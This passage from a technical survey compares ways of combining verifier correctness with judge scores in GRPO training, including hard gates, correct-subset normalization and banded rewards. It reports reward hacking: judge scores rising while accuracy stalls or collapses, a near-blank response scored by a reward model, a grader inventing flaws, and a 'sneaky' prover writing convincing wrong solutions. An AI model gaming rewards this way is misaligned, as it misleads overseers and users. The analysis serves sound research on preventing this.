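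Adding the rewards shortened the proofs most but made them somewhat less correct. Equal-right advantage shortened them about a third as much without reducing correctness. Its run also used a training set with more hard problems, because the researchers gave each method the mixture that suited it best.

### ReCode's test of a gated reasoning score

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a floor-form gate with a learned judge of reasoning. They call the training method Consistency-Gated GRPO (CG-GRPO), though they called it Posterior-GRPO in an earlier version of the paper.

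The judge is a reward model with seven billion parameters, which takes less compute to run on every response than a large language model. To train it, the researchers had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct write reasoning for programming problems, then write improved and deliberately damaged versions of it. The edits targeted factual accuracy, logical rigour and coherence. A damaged version might contain a false statement or skip a necessary step. The reward model learned from pairs of these texts to score the better one higher.

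The reward model is only modestly accurate. On 219 pairs of reasoning processes that the researchers checked by hand, it picked the better one 62.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for GPT-4-Turbo and 50% for guessing. It scores only the reasoning, so a sensible plan can receive a high score even if the program that follows it fails.

The full reward is

$$R_i = R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{out}} + \mathbb{I}(R_{\text{out}} = 1)\,R_{\text{proc}}$$

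R_fmt is 1 for a response in the required format, and R_out is 1 if the program passes every test. R_proc is the reward model's score between 0 and 1, and the indicator 𝕀 is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise. A response in the required format gets a total reward of 1 if its program fails any test and between 2 and 3 if it passes them all.

Fan and colleagues tested the gate by training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for 500 steps with this formula and with two looser ones. Direct addition gave R_proc to every response. A soft gate multiplied R_proc by the share of tests the program passed. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, the hard gate consistently did best and direct addition did worst.

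Under direct addition, the process reward rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while benchmark performance stagnated. With the hard gate, the process reward grew slowly and stayed moderate as performance improved. Even under direct addition, a wrong program could not outscore a correct one, since a wrong program with the right format scored at most 2 and a correct program scored at least 2. The failure supports the earlier argument that ranking correct answers above wrong ones is not enough, because when every response in a group is wrong, the judge's score still determines which ones training reinforces.

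Separate runs compared the gated reward with correctness and format rewards alone.

| Model and test | Before training | Without the judge | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, average of programming tests | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of mathematics tests | 24.5 | 48.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 30.7 | 32.5 | 36.1 |

The programming gains varied with problem difficulty. Accuracy on easy LiveCodeBench problems rose from 58.5% without the judge to 68.3% with it, but accuracy on hard ones stayed at 9.7%. In mathematics, the MATH-500 score did not change, and the 2024 AIME score rose from 26.7% to 33.3%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The model generated 23.4% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench, so ReCode's programs did not depend on longer reasoning.

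These runs show that training with a gated reasoning score can work better than training with no reasoning score. Only the 500-step runs compare gating the score with adding it, and they cover one model and one benchmark. The models had at most seven billion parameters. The researchers also limited responses in training to about 4,000 tokens, while long reasoning can exceed 30,000.

### Alternatives to a gate

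A gate matters more on some tasks than on others. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) found that multiplying two rewards instead of adding them made little difference in bug fixing but a large difference on an arithmetic-puzzle programming task where cheating was easy.

Another option is to remove the judge's reward during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on the outcome reward plus a judge's score for each turn. When the judge's score had a fixed weight, the judge's reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. By the end, 44.1% of the agent's attempts ran out of room before finishing, compared with 0.3% with the outcome reward alone.

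The researchers then reduced the judge's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three of the four task types, the average score was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from outcome-only training. On the fourth, Fine Cut, the score rose by 0.141 over the untrained model, while outcome-only training raised it by 0.050. The schedule gave the agent early guidance even on failed attempts, which a hard gate cannot do. But the researchers chose the dates after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, and another task might need different ones.

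### How strict the gate should be

A soft gate seems attractive for programming because a program that passes nine of ten tests looks closer to success than one that passes none. If program C passes nine of ten, it earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under a soft version of the floor form, and its advantage is −0.31, compared with −0.98 under the hard gate. If every program in the group fails at least one test, C may get a positive advantage.

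The share of tests a program passes is an unreliable measure of how close it is to being correct. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that using this share as the reward did not reliably beat rewarding only programs that pass every test. Rewarding the share gave more groups a training signal, but the updates did not consistently favour fully correct programs, and partly correct programs in the same group could push the model in conflicting directions. The study used the share as the reward itself, but a gate that relies on the share has the same weakness, which may be why the soft gate did worse in ReCode.

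Verma prefers a smooth gate for question answering, where a partly correct answer can be useful. The gate is x·σ(x), where x is the overlap with the reference answer and σ is the logistic function. It equals 0.31 at an overlap of 0.5 and 0.73 at a perfect match, so a half-right answer gets about 43% of the largest possible bonus. This partial credit is the practical benefit. Another reason given is that the reward stays differentiable, which doesn't matter for GRPO because it never differentiates the reward. Verma also warns that on a very hard task, too strict a gate leaves the model with no signal at the start of training.

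*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares three levels of strictness. Its method, SCALF, trains a model to write software tests. Given a problem and a faulty program, the model must produce an input that exposes the bug and state the correct output for that input. It earns one point for the input and one for the output, and a reward model scores each step of its reasoning.

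The only thing the researchers varied was when the step scores counted. The first row below comes from the same paper's run with ordinary GRPO and no step scores.

| When step scores count | Correct output | Both conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 81.69% | 25.17% |
| Always | 78.26% | 23.34% |
| When either condition holds | 80.32% | 24.03% |
| Only when both hold | 84.21% | 27.69% |

Both looser rules did worse than using no step scores. The gate that required only one of several conditions was too easy to pass, because meeting the easiest condition was enough. About 80% of the model's tests stated a correct output, which a model can achieve by choosing a simple input that doesn't trigger the bug.

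The four success rates correspond to 110, 102, 105 and 121 of the 437 evaluation tasks. The three-task difference between the looser rules means little, and the training settings list only one random seed. The 19-task difference between no gate and the full gate is more substantial. The fully gated step scores also beat ordinary GRPO by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points on two other benchmarks and with a smaller model.

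Gan and colleagues print one response from the ungated run that has only the words "Logical flaw" under the bug analysis heading and nothing in the later sections. The reward model had learned from meaningful reasoning, so it had no reliable way to score a blank template. It was right on 77% of 450 reasoning steps with human-checked labels, but that is weak evidence of how it handles responses like this one.

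SCALF's gate applies only to the judge's score, so a response that meets one condition still earns the point for it. ReCode also worked with partial credit for programs. In a 400-step test, Fan and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail reward with one that gave +1 for passing, −0.3 for failing tests, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for code that didn't compile. Combining this with the gated reasoning score raised the LiveCodeBench average to 27.1, compared with 25.3 for ReCode alone and 24.1 for the graded reward alone, but the score on hard problems fell from 9.7 to 6.9.

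### Gates where no full checker exists

For some tasks, a program can rule out certain failures but can't establish correctness. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, trained an agent to repair code that would not compile. A patch is wrong if the code still doesn't compile, but it can also make the code compile just by deleting the part that caused the error.

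Their layered reward gives 0.5 to a patch that compiles. A language model then compares the compiling patch with a reference repair, and the patch earns another 0.5 if the two are judged functionally equivalent. When the researchers rewarded compilation alone, the compilation rate rose early and then fell, and correct repairs did not increase. Requiring both conditions for any reward gave an accuracy of 0.475, compared with 0.480 for the layered reward, a difference of two repairs on 400 test cases. Patches also compiled more often with the layered reward (86.3% versus 84.3%).

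A judge also scores each step the agent takes, but only in attempts that compile. The scores determine how the update is distributed among the steps of an attempt, and don't enter the reward. For example, if two steps of equal length score 0.9 and 0.3, their average is 0.6. If the attempt has a positive advantage, the first step gets 1.5 times the usual weight and the second gets 0.5 times. If the advantage is negative, the weights are swapped, so the update penalizes the worse step more.

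With this design, an overly high step score cannot reinforce a bad attempt, because the advantage keeps its sign. Adding the step scores raised accuracy from 0.48 to 0.53 and cut the average number of steps from 23.50 to 17.02. Li, Su and colleagues did not test step scores on attempts that failed to compile, so the result is stronger evidence for the weighting than for the gate.

For open-ended tasks, designers require basic validity, rather than a correct answer, before the judge's score counts. *Learning What to Change* (2026) trains a tutoring agent that updates a learner's files and records. A program checks for critical violations, such as corrupting those records, and any violation makes the reward zero. Otherwise, the program's checks of the agent's actions and their order count for 70% of the reward, and a judge's score for teaching quality counts for 30%. An agent that avoids violations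 but accomplishes nothing could still earn up to 0.3 if the judge rated it highly.

*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) uses several thresholds to train a model that writes applications. An application with an invalid format or source earns 0, and one with valid source that appears unable to run earns 0.1. The rest earn between 0.2 and 1 according to a rubric. These thresholds keep polished but unusable work from earning rubric credit, but a working application with the wrong business logic can still earn some, so the rubric has to catch that mistake.

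### Gated rewards at AI laboratories

The idea predates most of this work. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a "Correctness-Gated Convincingness" reward at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a small model scored how convincing they were. The large model had to write convincing solutions that were correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. A solution whose correctness matched the role received the small model's score, and any other received −2.

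This gate trained less well than a rule that gave below-average scores a penalty of −1 whether or not the solution matched its role. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly adopted different styles under the gate, so the small model could tell them apart by style and learned less about correctness. They also caution that they may not have tuned the gated version well. The result is weak evidence against gating when the judge is fixed and every response aims to be correct, because the problem they describe arises from training the judge against a deliberately deceptive opponent.

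A February 2026 technical report describes a gate in a released model. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, trains a three-billion-parameter model on programming in two stages. The first rewards the share of tests passed. The second adds a reward for efficient algorithms, but only when the program passes every test:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correctness}} + \mathbb{I}(\text{all tests pass})\,R_{\text{time}}$$

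A specialized judge model estimates how the program's running time grows with input size and compares this with the best known solution. During the second stage, the time reward rose substantially and the correctness reward rose a little. This shows that the model can learn to write more efficient programs without becoming less correct, though the curves cover only the run that limited the time reward to correct answers, with no unrestricted run for comparison. The laboratory also introduced the time reward late, when the model could already solve many problems and would often qualify for it.

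DeepSeek used a product when it trained a model to grade proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first rewarded the grader for matching the scores that human experts gave. The grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained another model to assess whether the reported flaws were real, and multiplied the reward by that model's score:

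$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The expert's score can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and R_score is 1 minus the distance between the grader's score and the expert's. This makes R_score a soft gate, since a grader that misses by 0.5 can still earn half of the reward. The average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss in scoring accuracy. The model that measured this quality had also supplied part of the reward, so some of the increase could come from the grader learning to produce analyses that this model rates highly.

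The product suits this task because a correct score with invented reasons is not worth rewarding. DeepSeek instead uses a weighted sum for the model that writes the proofs and then assesses them, with a weight of 0.76 on the proof and 0.24 on the self-assessment. The self-assessment earns credit only to the extent that it agrees with the grader's score and reports real flaws. A worthless proof can therefore earn up to 0.24 if the model rates it as worthless, and nothing if the model rates it as perfect. A hard gate on the proof's correctness would give zero reward in both cases, so the model would have no incentive to report a mistake.

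## Using the judge to rank correct answers against each other

A hard gate stops wrong answers from earning the judge's credit, but a single reward still has to separate right answers from wrong ones and careful reasoning from careless reasoning. Tan and colleagues' method, Process-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO), instead computes one advantage from correctness and another from the judge's score, then adds them. The second advantage compares correct responses only with each other, which is called correct-subset normalization.

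### How PAPO calculates the advantage

PAPO starts with the usual GRPO advantage for correctness, calculated over all G responses. It then takes the set C of correct responses and normalizes their judge scores within that set:

$$A_i^{\text{judge}} = \frac{s_i - \mathrm{mean}_C(s)}{\mathrm{std}_C(s)}$$

Wrong responses get 0 for this part. So does a lone correct response, because there is no other correct response to compare it with. The total advantage is the sum of the two parts.

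In the four-response example, the correct responses A and B have judge scores of 0.9 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.65 and their standard deviation is 0.25, so A gets (0.9 − 0.65)/0.25 = +1 and B gets −1.

| Response | Checker | Judge's score | Correctness part | Judge part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.9 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| B | correct | 0.4 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | wrong | 0.9 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
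| D | wrong | 0.2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Training discourages C, the persuasive wrong answer, exactly as much as D. The judge doesn't have to read either answer, which saves computation. B's advantage falls from +1 when only correctness is rewarded to 0, so the update neither encourages nor discourages B.

An earlier NVIDIA method, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), also normalizes each reward separately, over the whole group, before adding them. Without a gate, this would give C an advantage of −0.03 in the example, because its high judge score almost cancels the penalty for being wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest counting an easy reward only when the response also earns a harder one. With that condition, A gets +2.55, B gets +1.20, and C and D both get −1.88. These figures leave out GDPO's last step, which rescales the advantages across the whole batch. Unlike PAPO, this version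 still compares the correct responses' judge scores with the zeros of the wrong ones, so B keeps a clearly positive advantage.

### How a small difference in score becomes a large one

When a group has two correct responses with different judge scores, the judge's part is always +1 for one and −1 for the other. Even if A scored 0.90 and B scored 0.89, their totals would be +2 and 0. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out the same property in ordinary GRPO with two samples, where dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference. That study doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without that step, scores of 0.90 and 0.89 would contribute only +0.005 and −0.005.

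Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, show how much this magnification can reduce accuracy. They tested an existing method that penalizes each correct response according to how many standard deviations longer it is than the group average. On easy problems, the responses were nearly the same length, so a few extra tokens counted as a large excess. After 800 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 was 76.0% with one penalty setting and 60.5% with another, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO. Scores on the harder AIME problems hardly changed. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, a model trained this way wrote one line of working and gave the wrong answer.

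A coarse rubric offers some protection because two scores can't differ by a trivial amount. The judge in PAPO's main experiments, for example, gives only 0, 0.5 or 1. But a single mistake by the judge can still have a large effect. If all eight responses in a group are correct and the judge gives seven of them 1 but wrongly gives the other 0.5, that response gets an advantage of −2.65.

### Correct answers with negative advantages

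If k of the G responses are correct, each correct one gets √((G−k)/k) for correctness. The lowest possible judge part is −√(k−1), which occurs when one correct response scores below all the others and the others tie. The total can therefore be negative whenever

$$k^2 > G$$

In a group of four with two correct responses, k² equals G, so B's total is zero. In a group of eight, three correct responses are enough for k² to exceed G.

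| Correct responses out of eight | Correctness part | Lowest judge part | Lowest total for a correct response | Total for a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.73 | −1.00 | +0.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −1.41 | −0.12 | −0.77 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −2.00 | −1.23 | −1.29 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.45 | −2.07 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | −2.65 | −2.65 | none |

In groups of eight, the size Tan and colleagues used, every correct response still has a higher advantage than every wrong one, but this isn't guaranteed in groups of nine or more. With eight correct responses out of 16, for example, the lowest-ranked correct one can get an advantage of −1.65 while the wrong ones get −1, so training would discourage that correct response more strongly than the wrong ones.

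During PAPO's training, the lowest advantage for a correct response was about −1.49. Tan and colleagues consider this a benefit, because it discourages solutions that reach the right answer through poor reasoning.

In *DRPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view, arguing that models lose accuracy when training penalizes length because some correct answers get negative advantages. In their example, three of six responses are correct, and a length penalty leaves them with rewards of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, while the wrong ones earn 0. Under GRPO, the longest correct response then has an advantage of −0.17, compared with +1 without the penalty.

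DRPO also compares correct responses only with each other, but gives them positive weights instead of scores centred on zero. Each weight is exp(r/λ) divided by the average of that quantity over the correct responses, where r is the length reward. A long correct answer gets a smaller weight, but never a negative one. PAPO can give correct responses negative scores. If the three rewards in the example were judge scores, PAPO would give the lowest-ranked correct response −0.37, further below zero than under GRPO. Correct-subset normalization keeps wrong answers from affecting the ranking, but any ranking centred on zero gives some correct answers negative scores.

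Other methods limit the effect without removing it. *ARBOR* (2026), which trains search agents, shrinks below-average judge scores so that a response isn't penalized heavily just for being less preferred. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, whose method is also abbreviated PAPO, prevents the auxiliary advantage from reversing the sign set by correctness. A final normalization can still move a correct response's advantage below zero.

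### Results on competition mathematics

Tan and colleagues ran their main comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge. They left out training problems that a reference model never solved. The main test was OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems.

Training on the judge's score alone raised accuracy to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. Responses then grew much longer, because longer answers received higher scores, while accuracy stopped improving. In the collapse described earlier, after step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps and responses reached about 6,500 tokens. The researchers suggest a feedback loop in which the judge gives some credit to a long wrong answer, GRPO turns that credit into a positive advantage, and the model produces more answers like it. The timing fits this account, since length increased before accuracy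 collapsed. The collapse was worst on hard problems. On an easier number theory problem, the collapsed model was still correct in all three attempts, but its responses were about three times as long as those of the model trained on correctness alone.

None of the methods that included the checker collapsed. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Training signal | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
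|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 46.3 | 80.2 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Product of correctness and judge's score | 46.7 | 80.2 | 12.1 | 10.2 |
| Separate advantages, judge normalized over full group | 49.6 | 81.2 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| PAPO | 51.3 | 82.3 | 15.8 | 13.1 |

The OlympiadBench comparison uses each method's best checkpoint. With a correctness-only reward, accuracy peaked at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090. PAPO's accuracy kept rising, so PAPO led by 8.3 points at the end of training.

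PAPO also beat the baseline with other models, winning 28 of 30 comparisons across six benchmarks and five models with three to 14 billion parameters. Both losses were with the smallest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-3B. The gain on OlympiadBench ranged from 3.3 points for that model to 6.1 for Qwen3-4B. On HumanEval, a programming test, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 39.3% to 52.5%, although all the training problems were mathematical. Adding PAPO's judge component to four other variants of GRPO raised OlympiadBench accuracy by 2.6 to 5.9 points.

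The researchers attribute the gain largely to groups in which every response is correct, where correctness alone gives no signal. They call this loss "signal exhaustion." The share of responses with no signal rose to 69% under correctness-only training, compared with about 44% under PAPO.

PAPO can't restore the signal when all the correct responses receive the same judge score. Late in training, about 70% of groups had at least two correct responses and only 30% had fewer, so at least 14% of all responses must have come from all-correct groups with tied judge scores. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that when a rubric gives a whole group the same score, it is almost always because every response meets all the criteria. Its remedy is to train a second model to keep writing new rubrics as the first model improves.

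A more detailed rubric can also break ties. Tan and colleagues replaced the three-level rubric with a five-level one and the judge with the larger GPT-OSS-120B, which raised OlympiadBench accuracy from 51.3% to 54.7%. They made both changes at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Why the product did worse than PAPO

Tan and colleagues argue that the product yields only a small gain because it gives almost no signal in all-correct groups with similar judge scores, and because in mixed groups the difference between right and wrong answers overwhelms the judge's score.

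When every response in a group is correct, the product and PAPO give identical advantages, so the explanation about all-correct groups is mistaken. The product equals the judge's score, which GRPO normalizes over the whole group. PAPO's correctness part is zero, and its judge part normalizes the same scores over the same responses. If the scores are equal, both methods give advantages of zero. The small floor under the denominator doesn't make the methods differ, because unequal scores on the three-level rubric have a standard deviation of at least 0.165 in a group of eight.

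*HaPRL* (2026), which trains agents to search images, uses a plain product and likewise notes that it preserves the differences within all-correct groups. In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found that a gated penalty for redundant checking has its full effect in these groups, no matter how small its weight. They considered this a problem, so they switched to DAPO, which discards all-correct groups. Li, Lou and colleagues also filter them out.

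PAPO and the product also agree in all-wrong groups, where both give zero. They agree in groups with one correct response too, unless the judge scores that response 0. The difference in accuracy must therefore come mainly from mixed groups with at least two correct responses, or from how the researchers ran the experiments.

PAPO separates correct answers more widely in mixed groups, such as one where four of eight responses are correct and the judge scores three of those 1 and the fourth 0.5.

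| Method | Correct, scored 1 | Correct, scored 0.5 | Wrong | Gap between the correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | +1.21 | +0.13 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Separate advantages, full group | +2.21 | +1.13 | −1.94 | 1.08 |
| PAPO | +1.58 | −0.73 | −1.00 | 2.31 |

The gap between correct answers is more than twice as large under PAPO as under the product, which supports the researchers' point about mixed groups. But the size of this gap can't explain the full-group variant's result. In that variant, wrong answers get a judge score of 0, so its judge part equals the product's whole advantage, and the variant only adds the ordinary correctness advantage to it. It separates correct answers by the same amount as the product in every group, yet it was 2.9 points more accurate on OlympiadBench.

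The variant adds a stronger contrast between right and wrong answers in mixed groups, which may account for its gain over the product, if that gain is more than variation between runs. PAPO's further gain of 1.7 points over the variant could come from its wider separation of correct answers. That gain is also small, not much larger than the 1.3-point difference between PAPO's best checkpoints in two separate sets of runs (51.3% and 50.0%). The evidence for giving the judge its own advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence for calculating that advantage only over correct answers.

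These results weaken the claim that PAPO succeeds because it restores the signal in all-correct groups. The product restores the same signal but improved accuracy by only 0.4 points. Either that signal adds little by itself, or the product run differed in some other way. The runs did differ in response length, which reached at most about 1,700 tokens under the product and about 4,600 under PAPO. Measuring the share of responses without signal under the product would help settle this, because that share should also have fallen well below 69%.

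Another experiment suggests that the share of responses with a signal is not the whole explanation. Halving the weight of PAPO's judge part lowered OlympiadBench accuracy by about three points but left that share almost unchanged. In all-correct groups, GRPO's normalization cancels the weight on a gated bonus. PAPO applies its weight after normalization, so a designer can control how strongly the judge affects those groups.

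The Qwen3-4B runs could provide a more direct test because they used DAPO, which normally discards groups in which every answer is correct. If the researchers kept that rule, the whole gain of 6.1 points came from mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers. Their list of DAPO settings includes clipping and the penalty for overlong responses, but not this rule.

### Random scores, length and human graders

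To test whether any difference in score between correct answers would help, Tan and colleagues replaced the judge's score with random numbers or the length of the response. The table gives accuracy on OlympiadBench in percent.

| Signal added to correctness | Best checkpoint | Step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| Judge's score, correct subset (PAPO) | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| Random score with three levels, correct subset | 42.4 | 37.4 |
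| Random score with five levels, correct subset | 42.9 | 38.5 |
| Length, correct subset | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| Length, full group | 43.1 | 1.7 |

Random scores also restored a signal in all-correct groups, but they reduced accuracy below what rewarding correctness alone achieved, so the content of the judge's scores matters. Rewarding length among correct answers helped only at first, so longer reasoning might explain part of PAPO's early gain.

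The two length runs are the clearest evidence for excluding wrong answers. With full-group normalization, a long wrong answer could get a positive auxiliary advantage, and accuracy fell to 1.7%. When only correct answers could get a positive auxiliary advantage, accuracy ended at 40.5%. The full-group variant in the earlier comparison doesn't test the effect of excluding wrong answers, because it had already set their judge scores to zero.

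Three annotators also graded 500 responses to MATH-500 problems without seeing the judge's scores, and their majority vote set the human grade. The judge matched the human grade on 94.6% of the 332 responses with a correct answer. Giving every correct answer the top score would have matched on only about 72%, so the judge detected real differences in the reasoning. Agreement was almost the same for short and long responses.

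An error rate of 5.4% is low for a single response, but PAPO compares several at once. If errors were independent, about 36% of groups of eight correct responses would contain at least one error. The rate was also measured on responses from the model before training. The longest quarter of those averaged about 1,500 tokens, while PAPO's responses later reached 4,600.

### Comparing steps from successful and failed attempts

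Some methods for training agents normalize the judge's scores over every attempt, including failures. An agent that takes 30 actions may do most of them well and still fail, and excluding the attempt would discard the judge's scores for the good actions. *Dr.Credit* (2026), for example, normalizes its scores over all the intermediate turns in a group when training research agents.

*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to operate desktop software by looking at the screen. A judge divides each attempt into subgoals and scores every action from 0 to 1, based on whether the agent carried it out and whether it helped. In one attempt, the agent failed to turn on Chrome's Do Not Track setting, but the judge gave it credit for opening the settings and privacy pages.

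The method standardizes these scores over every step of all eight attempts at the same task. It then adds half of the result to the attempt's correctness advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + 0.5\,A_{i,t}^{\text{judge}}$$

Here t is the step. If half of the attempts succeed, each failed attempt has a correctness advantage of −1, and a step in a failed attempt gets a positive total only if its judge score is more than two standard deviations above average. If only one of the eight attempts succeeds, each failed attempt has a correctness advantage of −0.38, and the step's judge score needs to be only more than 0.76 standard deviations above average.

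The judge's mistakes can therefore reinforce actions in failed attempts. PAPO prevents this for wrong answers. On one benchmark, the judge approved 26.8% of the steps that human annotators had marked as bad, which was still better than most of the alternatives tested.

Shang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of three programs, Chrome and two office applications. Over three evaluations on 140 tasks, these agents succeeded an average of 34.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, compared with an average of 30.4% for agents trained on outcomes alone. On the 65 tasks left out of training, success rose from 6.2% to 9.2%, a gain of about two tasks. They didn't test a version that normalized the scores over successful attempts only, so the result doesn't establish which approach works better for agents.

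*SAEPO* (2026) compared two ways of normalizing the scores it assigns to individual tokens in a solution. Normalizing the tokens of correct and wrong solutions together gave an average accuracy of 38.68% across six benchmarks, compared with 36.60% for normalizing them separately. This doesn't contradict PAPO's result, because SAEPO's separate version still ranked tokens within wrong solutions, whereas PAPO gives wrong responses no judge advantage. It suggests that the best comparison set depends on whether the score applies to a whole response or to its parts.

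## Hard problems, where few or no attempts are correct

With a hard gate or correct-subset normalization, the judge's scores affect training only when at least two responses in a group are correct. A lone correct response gets the same advantage whether the judge gave it 0.3 or 0.9.

When every answer in a group is wrong, a model trained on correctness alone also learns nothing, so the gate does not make hard problems harder to learn than they already are under that training. But the gate does prevent the model from learning from the judge's grades on wrong answers. Those grades are useful if they are higher for answers closer to a solution, and harmful if they are higher for answers that are more persuasive.

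### How often the judge has nothing to rank

Suppose each response is correct with probability p, independently of the others. A group of G responses is all wrong with probability (1−p)^G, and the judge can rank correct answers with probability

$$1-(1-p)^G-Gp(1-p)^{G-1}$$

At a success rate of p = 0.05 and a group size of G = 8, about 66% of groups contain no correct response, 28% contain one and 6% contain two or more. The judge therefore has no effect in about 94% of groups. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates and group sizes.

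| Success rate | G = 8: all wrong | G = 8: two or more correct | G = 16: all wrong | G = 16: two or more correct | G = 64: all wrong | G = 64: two or more correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | 0.3% | 85.1% | 1.1% | 52.6% | 13.5% |
| 5% | 66.3% | 5.7% | 44.0% | 18.9% | 3.8% | 83.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 18.7% | 18.5% | 48.5% | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 49.7% | 2.8% | 85.9% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

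Tan and colleagues left out problems that their reference model never solved, so PAPO's gains say nothing about such problems.

Hard problems can make up a large part of a training set. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) counted the problems on which every sampled response failed. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the share was 45.6% on MATH, a widely used training set, and 82.9% on the harder DAPO-MATH. After one pass through the data with GRPO, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the shares after training were only slightly lower, at 39.3% and 77.5%.

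These training runs used eight responses per problem. If the model had the same chance of solving every problem, that chance would have to be about 11% for 39.9% of groups to be all wrong. But the small model solved about 40% of MATH-500 after GRPO training, and at a uniform rate of 40%, fewer than 2% of groups would be all wrong. The failures must therefore be concentrated on problems that the model almost never solves. Some may also be unfinished answers, because the small model was limited to 512 tokens per response.

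### Sampling larger groups

The simplest remedy is to sample more responses per problem. At a success rate of 5%, a group needs 14 responses for an even chance of at least one correct response, and 34 for at least two. At 1%, it needs 69 and 168 responses, respectively.

Larger groups also allow more of the correct responses to be ranked against each other. Eight groups of eight on the same problem take about as much compute to generate as one group of 64, and at a success rate of 5% both produce 3.2 correct responses on average. About 1.0 of those shares a group with another correct response in the groups of eight, compared with about 3.1 in the group of 64. The drawback is that the same compute could have covered eight different problems in groups of eight.

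With this remedy, credit still depends on the checker, but it can't help when the success rate is effectively zero. For those problems, the designer has to get a signal from the wrong answers or find a way to produce better attempts.

### What each method does when every answer is wrong

Suppose A and B in the four-response example were also wrong, while the judge's scores stayed at 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2. The table gives the advantages under each method.

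| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone, hard gate or PAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum, with any positive weight on the judge | +0.97 | −0.65 | +0.97 | −1.30 |
| Separate advantages, judge normalized over all responses | +0.97 | −0.65 | +0.97 | −1.30 |
| Equal-right advantage | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | −1 |

The sum reinforces both persuasive wrong answers. Equal-right advantage, if applied to such a group, would discourage the two low-scoring responses and leave the others alone. A soft gate gives no signal on a problem with a single right-or-wrong answer, but on a programming problem it can favour a program that passes some of the tests.

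### HERO's two bands

A banded reward lets the judge grade wrong answers but keeps their scores well below those of correct answers. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, mostly at Meta, developed a version called HERO in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025). Its judge is AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics.

HERO separates the correct responses from the wrong ones, then rescales the judge's scores within each set so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If uᵢ is the rescaled score, the reward is

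$$\hat r_i = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u_i & \text{if the checker fails the response} \\ 1-\beta + 2\beta u_i & \text{if the checker passes it} \end{cases}$$

For problems whose answers a program can easily check, α and β are both 0.05. Wrong answers then earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and correct answers between 0.95 and 1.05. In the original four-response example, where A and B are correct, the result is as follows.

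| Response | Checker | Judge's score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.9 | 1.05 | +1.09 |
| B | correct | 0.4 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| C | wrong | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| D | wrong | 0.2 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

C does slightly better than D but still gets a strongly negative advantage. B keeps almost all of its credit for being correct. In a group like this one, the judge has little influence on either correct or incorrect attempts.

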